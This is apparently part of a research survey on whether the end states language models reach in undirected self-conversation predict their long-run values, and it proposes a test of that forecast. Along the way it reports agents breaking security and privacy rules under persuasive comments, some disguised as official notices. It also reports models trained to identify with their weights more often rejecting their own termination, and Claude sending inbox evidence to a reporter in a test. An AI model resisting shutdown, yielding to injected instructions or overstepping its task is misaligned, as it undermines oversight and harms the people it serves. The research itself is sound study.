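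When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate under pressure rose to 100% by the ninth request. When the rule put usefulness of data ahead of privacy, both GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted toward privacy, and they seldom drifted the other way. Grok, however, broke a privacy rule when comments argued that raw data were more useful. Repeated persuasion can explain why violations grew, because comments accumulated in the context. Harder requests at the end can't be the reason, since the requests came in random order.

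The agents may have drifted without any change in their values. GPT-5 mini may have favoured security from the start and followed the rule less as arguments against it built up. Some comments were also written to look like official notices, including one that cited legal risk and banned raw personal data with immediate effect. An agent could reasonably have treated that as a newer instruction from the same company.

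### Shops, radio stations and an AI village

Reports on real deployments cover much longer periods, but they are case reports without controls, and their authors chose which incidents to describe. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small office shop. Anthropic gave the agent note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. In that phase, another agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, and the two agents discussed business in a private channel.

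Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents used this phrase and also mentioned revenue of $527, an "infinite pipeline" of sales and a running time of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Anthropic pointed out the resemblance to the spiritual ending of Claude's self-conversations. Both agents ran on the same model, so their chats were close to a self-conversation when there were no customers at night. Having a job evidently didn't prevent this ending, but firmer prompts did. Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened.

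Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also had four models run internet radio stations for six months. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, each started with the same prompt and $20. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* describes on-air characters that ranged from calm and polished to repetitive, conspiracy-minded and politically activist. Each model ran only one station, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from chance. Shimabukuro (2026) adds that the stations often became repetitive during the months when almost nobody was listening. That would fit the pattern in closed loops, but the article, which was written with ChatGPT's help, is weak evidence.

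In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. According to Menon and colleagues' summary of the 2025 results, even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. Such failures may reflect a loss of competence rather than a change of goal.

The AI Village gives agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals over nine months. During a chess game, Gemini 3 Pro apparently came to believe that a person was operating its computer and needed coffee. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents leaving essays, handoff notes and poems for later versions of themselves. Outdated notes can mislead every agent that reads them. Neither report describes a common end state like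 the one in the shop. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks, which may keep the agents from settling into one.

### Memory, stated values and choices

Notes and stored memories can also alter an agent's choices without a long session. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios in which the agent's memory held facts about a user's personality, such as thrift or impatience, that had no bearing on the task. These facts often changed the settings that the agent chose for its tools, making them worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers compared different memories, not early and late sessions, so the effect they found is immediate, and it could recur whenever the agent retrieves the same memory.

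Agents that remember a user also face a trade-off. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. The models that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift in opinions, while those that kept closer to the facts missed when a user had really changed their mind.

Two other studies from 2026 tracked values over time through what models said rather than what they chose. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models, including Gemma-3-27B, to express either strong benevolence or its opposite, then continued the conversation for 100 turns without repeating the prompt. In both cases the models' responses moved toward neutral, slightly faster from the negative setting. This could indicate an attractor, but a model that stopped mentioning benevolence might also score as neutral, and the test didn't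 measure how the model would act.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles based on the World Values Survey and had them talk repeatedly. Only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B drifted under the stricter of two definitions. Yet characters assigned a balance between survival and self-expression often came across as more concerned with survival. The study measured drift from each character's first two conversations, so a model can have a low drift rate even if it misrepresents the assigned values from the start, as long as it does so consistently.

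## Whether these end states predict where a model's values would settle

The experiments so far don't justify using the end states a language model reaches when nobody steers it to predict where its values would settle after long use without human correction. Some end states are reproducible, but a change of format or character can alter them, and few studies have checked whether a model's choices converge along with its words. In most long use, the model also keeps receiving new material. The prediction is more plausible for periods when it receives none.

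### The argument

The inference from end states to values needs four premises:

1. A model has a reproducible end state.
2. The model determines this end state more than the set-up does.
3. What converges includes how the model chooses and acts, not only its themes and style.
4. Long use without supervision resembles a closed loop.

Therefore, the end state forecasts the model's later values.

An end state predicts where a model's values would settle only if every premise holds. If copies of a model converge only in theme and style, for instance, the end state predicts how the model will write but not what it will choose.

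### Whether the end state is reproducible

There is good evidence that the end states are reproducible for a few models. Copies of Claude Opus 4 kept reaching the same spiritual ending, and Ko and Geiping found similar endpoints when they repeated some debates with new random seeds. They also saw a similar pattern with a different embedding method.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested agents that had a lasting memory and received their own feedback, but had no partner and no task. Across 18 runs with six models, the agents planned projects, investigated their own thinking or theorised about their own nature. Some models did the same thing in every run. If each model had three runs and the three patterns were equally common, a given model would show the same pattern in all three by chance one time in nine. At least one of the six would do so about half the time,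 so three runs are weak evidence about any single model.

However, Kong and colleagues' conversations reached different end states after 1,000 rounds, even though they started almost identically. Researchers therefore need to show reproducibility for each model separately.

### Whether it belongs to the model

Different models often reach different end states from the same prompt, so the end state clearly depends on the model. But the set-up can matter just as much. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote spiritual text in nearly all its monologues but in few of its conversations.

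The character a model adopts also seems to affect where its conversations end. One reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* ran about 30 open-ended conversations between copies of GPT-4o, most of which ended in repeated bullet points about technology. Another reader started a conversation with a mystical character known as a spiral persona, and it ended in hushed, ritual prose, with lines such as "Let stillness be sovereign now". This reader found that such characters rarely emerge in a test but reliably lead to this kind of ending once they are present. GPT-4o therefore seems to have at least two end states.

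A model's preferences may depend on its character too. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. Pushing a model along this direction while it played an evil character made it more evil. The direction seems to track what the current character favours rather than a fixed set of goals.

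A defender of the forecast can reply that most use involves one character, the default assistant. In the Asterisk interview, Kyle Fish of Anthropic asks how easily a model can shift into another character, and how well a character predicts what the system will do. If it is hard to move a model out of the default character, a forecast for that character may be good enough. However, Lu and colleagues found that emotional and philosophical conversations moved the models they studied well away from it. The premise is safer in a weaker form, in which the model, its character and the format together determine the end state.

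### Whether choices converge too

Most of the experiments measured words, and even the stances in Ko and Geiping's debates were self-reports.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares what models say they would do with what they do, gives a reason to distrust such reports. A model's own answers scored 0.24 for predicting its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Some of that advantage may come from combining several models' answers, which would cancel out noise. But a question about capable AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well (0.28) as a question about the model itself. Models also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. An interview at the end of a self-conversation may therefore reveal more about a model's beliefs about AI than about its own values.

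Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how debate changed both models' stated positions and their actions. They recorded each model's position on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety questions, before and after a ten-round debate with a model from another family. To measure actions, they had the model choose among made-up tools or state what it would do. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases, about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4's (24.9%), but the two models' actions changed about equally often (40.6% and 40.0%).

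The timing also differed when one model tried to persuade another, with stated positions changing early in the conversation and actions changing more as it went on. A researcher relying on a questionnaire could therefore conclude that a conversation had settled while the model's choices were still changing. The experiment shows that talk can affect choices, but these models were trying to change each other's minds, so it doesn't show that undirected talk between copies has that effect.

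Models' preferences don't always affect how hard they try, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines whether a model performs better when success at a task brings about an outcome it ranks highly, and reports a gap between ranking and behaviour. Earlier research it summarises found that models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

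In Anthropic's office shop, one agent's stated priorities didn't match its decisions. Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, told the shopkeeping agent to "execute with discipline", but then approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to share preferences, such as technical jobs over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. Yet self-conversations end very differently from one model to another. If the endings revealed preferences, models with similar preferences should reach similar endings. The models may have similar preferences about work but different ones about how to use free time, which these comparisons would mostly miss.

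*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gives the best support for the premise. It trained models on descriptions of what they are, such as a set of weights or a single running instance, with no mention of preferences, intentions or actions. Models that learned to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would end those weights. For models that identified with the running instance, the increase was 52 points. Overall, 72 of 75 comparisons changed in the predicted direction. The models often became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training didn't make them more protective in general.

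Copies of a model often discuss what they are, and if they settled on a new description of themselves, their choices might change too. But the description may have a much weaker effect in a conversation, which changes only the context, than it did in training, which changed the models' weights.

### Whether long use resembles a closed loop

In ordinary use, the loop is open, because people keep bringing new requests and tools keep returning new results.

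*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation and unchanging safety. If so, nobody can take the safety of an isolated, self-improving society for granted, though not every such society will necessarily become unsafe. Because the argument concerns closed loops, it provides little evidence about agents that keep hearing from people.

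*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, the average content of posts settled quickly, but individual agents stayed varied and kept changing their vocabulary. The steady average is weak evidence of convergence, since an average over many independent writers can be steady even if each of them keeps changing. The lasting variety among individuals is better evidence, and it counts against convergence.

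In an informal test closer to a closed loop, the February survey's author used Moltbook's main prompts and some of its data to have agents talk at length in forum threads. Claude began discussing consciousness after about 20 turns, which suggests that a familiar theme can return when the same agents keep talking.

Repeated training on model output can also close the loop, but most of the traits that researchers added in those experiments didn't grow.

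### A weak pull against a steady push

Whether an attractor matters in open use depends on how strong it is compared with outside influences. Suppose that at each step a trait closes a fraction *k* of its distance from the attractor, while tasks and people push it away by a steady amount *u*:

next distance = (1 − *k*) × distance + *u*

The trait settles where the pull, *k* × distance, equals the push, *u*, so its distance from the attractor is *u*/*k*. If *k* is 0.02 and *u* is 0.01, that distance is 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is half the scale, and an observer might see no sign of an attractor.

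If the push stops, 98% of the distance remains after each step. Since 0.98³⁴ is about 0.5, the distance halves in about 34 steps, and it falls by 90% in about 114. A weak attractor may therefore have little effect until tasks and people stop supplying input, and then have a large one. This would fit the overnight chats between the agents in Anthropic's shop.

Instructions can act as a push too. In the simulated investment fund, a prompt that stressed the agent's only goal nearly eliminated goal drift.

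A closed loop can show where the attractor is and how strongly it pulls, but not how strongly outside influences will move the model away from it. When the pull is weak, small errors in estimating its strength also matter. If *k* is really 0.01 instead of 0.02, the resting distance doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Real pushes vary, which could help the forecast. If they are independent from step to step and average zero, the trait moves around the attractor with a standard deviation about five times that of the pushes, or about 0.5 for pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one deployment could then be far from the attractor, but the average over many deployments would be close to it. The pushes probably don't cancel out completely, though, because users want some of the same things, such as quick and agreeable answers.

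Restarts make the attractor a less reliable predictor of where a model's values would settle. If each session lasts 20 steps and the next begins with an empty context, the trait moves only a third of the way to the attractor before returning to its starting point. It can get further only if something carries over between sessions, such as stored memories or training on earlier output.

### What a model would endorse on reflection

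Even a reproducible end state may be what the model would endorse on reflection, a small bias that repetition has enlarged, or a product of the test format.

A reader of the February survey argued for treating end states as preferences. The reader suggested that GPT-5.2 might like engineering, because two copies of a model have almost complete freedom when no user is steering. The reply compared this with a person who eats a whole bowl of potato chips out of habit, which they would not have chosen to do if they had paused to notice that they were full and that eating more made them feel worse.

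Philosophers call the more thoughtful process reflective equilibrium. In it, people test their beliefs against one another and revise them at every level, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. For example, someone might believe in always keeping promises but also think it right to miss a lunch appointment to save a drowning child. These beliefs conflict, so the person has to change one, perhaps by allowing exceptions for emergencies. Repeating 50 times that promises matter would make the principle more familiar but wouldn't expose the conflict.

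The starting material matters too. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's version of the method, which uses judgments that people make under idealised circumstances and without errors. Knight's newer encyclopedia entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that Rawls wanted to deal with "irregularities and distortions" in what people happen to believe. Repetition can instead amplify distortions, because an accidental turn of phrase early in a conversation may shape everything that follows.

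Reflection also benefits from resources that a closed loop lacks. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes a person's reflection environment, meaning the options available, from their strategy for using those options. Its example of a good environment includes a well-informed adviser who knows several schools of philosophy and can help set up experiments. Two copies of a model have each other and a transcript. They know a lot of philosophy, but nothing in the format makes either copy raise objections, and both are likely to miss the same ones.

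Agreement can hide a conflict. *Justice After Identity* (2026) considers whether language models could help people reach reflective equilibrium, and warns that the models may "converge on safe abstractions" that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. Two copies of a model can likewise agree that everything is one without deciding what to do when a user's wishes would harm someone else.

A more structured process might come closer to reflection. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops algorithms for language models based on reflective equilibrium, and links the result to greater accuracy and truthfulness. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) cautions that optimisation looks for the best solution to a fixed objective, while reflective equilibrium also revises the principles. Both processes search for conflicts between beliefs,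 which an open-ended self-conversation doesn't have to do.

People can also have desires they don't endorse. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Harriet, who feels a sadistic wish for a co-worker to fail but wishes she didn't. A record of her impulses would misrepresent what she endorses. A model could likewise keep reaching an end state it doesn't endorse, so researchers would need to check whether it still favours that state after considering objections.

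### An enlarged bias or a product of the test

Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, and Sam Bowman argue that repetition enlarges a small bias. If so, the direction of the drift is evidence about the model but its size is not, and the bias should have little effect while the model is working on a task. This explanation fits style and theme better than opinions, since the stances in Ko and Geiping's debates didn't steadily become more extreme.

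The third reading gives more weight to the test in which copies of Opus 4 could leave the conversation. They usually left before the spiritual stage. Fish suggests in the Asterisk interview that the copies may not have wanted to reach that stage, and that having to continue the conversation forced them into it. Fish also notes that most people don't pursue blissful states, even though they know others claim to have reached them.

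In one artificial test, Claude found evidence of serious wrongdoing in an inbox and sent it to an obviously made-up address for an investigative reporter. Bowman thinks Claude knew better and was playing along with a cartoonish story. Bowman considers such transcripts informative, but less predictive of real behaviour than people might think. A test's wording can also mislead, and may explain part of the apparent drift to the right when groups of models discussed politics.

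Researchers could test these readings because each predicts different results. One test is to describe an end state to a fresh copy of the model, with arguments for and against it. If the model reached the state by reflection, good objections should change its verdict more than bad ones. If repetition enlarged a bias, the number of steps should matter more than the quality of the arguments. If the format produced the state, it should disappear when the copies can leave or the prompt changes. More than one reading may be partly right, because a format without an exit also gives a bias more time to build up.

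Given the early exits and the differences between formats, the amplified bias and the test format currently explain the spiritual ending better than reflection does. This may not hold for every end state. GPT-5.2 went back to writing procedures despite an instruction not to, which shows that the tendency is robust but not that the model would endorse it.

### A test that could refute the forecast

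Some results allow a rough comparison between how models talk and how they act over long runs. Fortune (2026) describes five simulated societies that the company Emergence planned to run for 15 days each. Four used a single model and one used a mixture. Claude's society had no crimes, and its agents approved 98% of proposals. Grok's had 183 crimes and died out within four days.

Grok agreed least and rebutted most in Ko and Geiping's debates, and a forecast of its society based on that behavior would have been roughly right. The same approach would probably have failed for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was among the most flattering debaters, but Fortune reports that the society run by Gemini 3 Flash had 683 crimes, the most of any. GPT-5-mini's society had only two crimes but lasted just seven days, so a low crime count doesn't mean that a society did well. These comparisons can't settle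 the question, because each model had only one society to itself and the debates and societies used different versions of Gemini.

A proper test would start with choices that require a model to give something up. For example, an agent selling software might have to choose between telling a customer about a fault and meeting its sales target. Researchers would first measure how often a fresh copy of each model makes each choice. The models would have to carry out their choices, as in Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' experiments.

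The researchers would then run short closed loops, perhaps 50 steps long, from widely different starting points. These loops would include monologues, self-conversations with and without an exit, and chains of rewriting. At several points the researchers would copy the context, as Ding and colleagues did, and give the copy the same kinds of choices. They would use the results to estimate each attractor's position and strength.

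Before any deployment, the researchers would publish a predicted end value for each model and each kind of choice. They would also have to state how much outside push they expected, perhaps estimated from a separate set of trial deployments. Otherwise, they could blame any failed prediction on the push.

The models would then work for several months in varied jobs, such as customer service, programming and research, with memory that carried over between sessions. Throughout, the researchers would present choices that blended in with the work. They would need many separate deployments, because choices made by one agent with one memory are not independent results.

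The forecast has to be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes. Suppose a fresh model reports the fault 70% of the time, and the closed loops predict that this will rise to 90%. If the deployed agents end up at 72%, assuming no change would have been more accurate. If this happened across most models and values, it would refute the forecast for deployments of this kind. The forecast also has to be more accurate than using the average end value across all the models. If that average predicts a model's choices as well as the model's own closed loops do, the loops have revealed nothing particular to that model.

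Some deployments should also include quiet periods, in which the agents keep running but receive no requests or news. With a *k* of 0.02, their choices should move halfway to the predicted value within about 34 steps, then move away when work resumes. If the choices don't move during the quiet periods, the pull measured in the short loops doesn't carry over to working agents, even under the conditions that favour it most.
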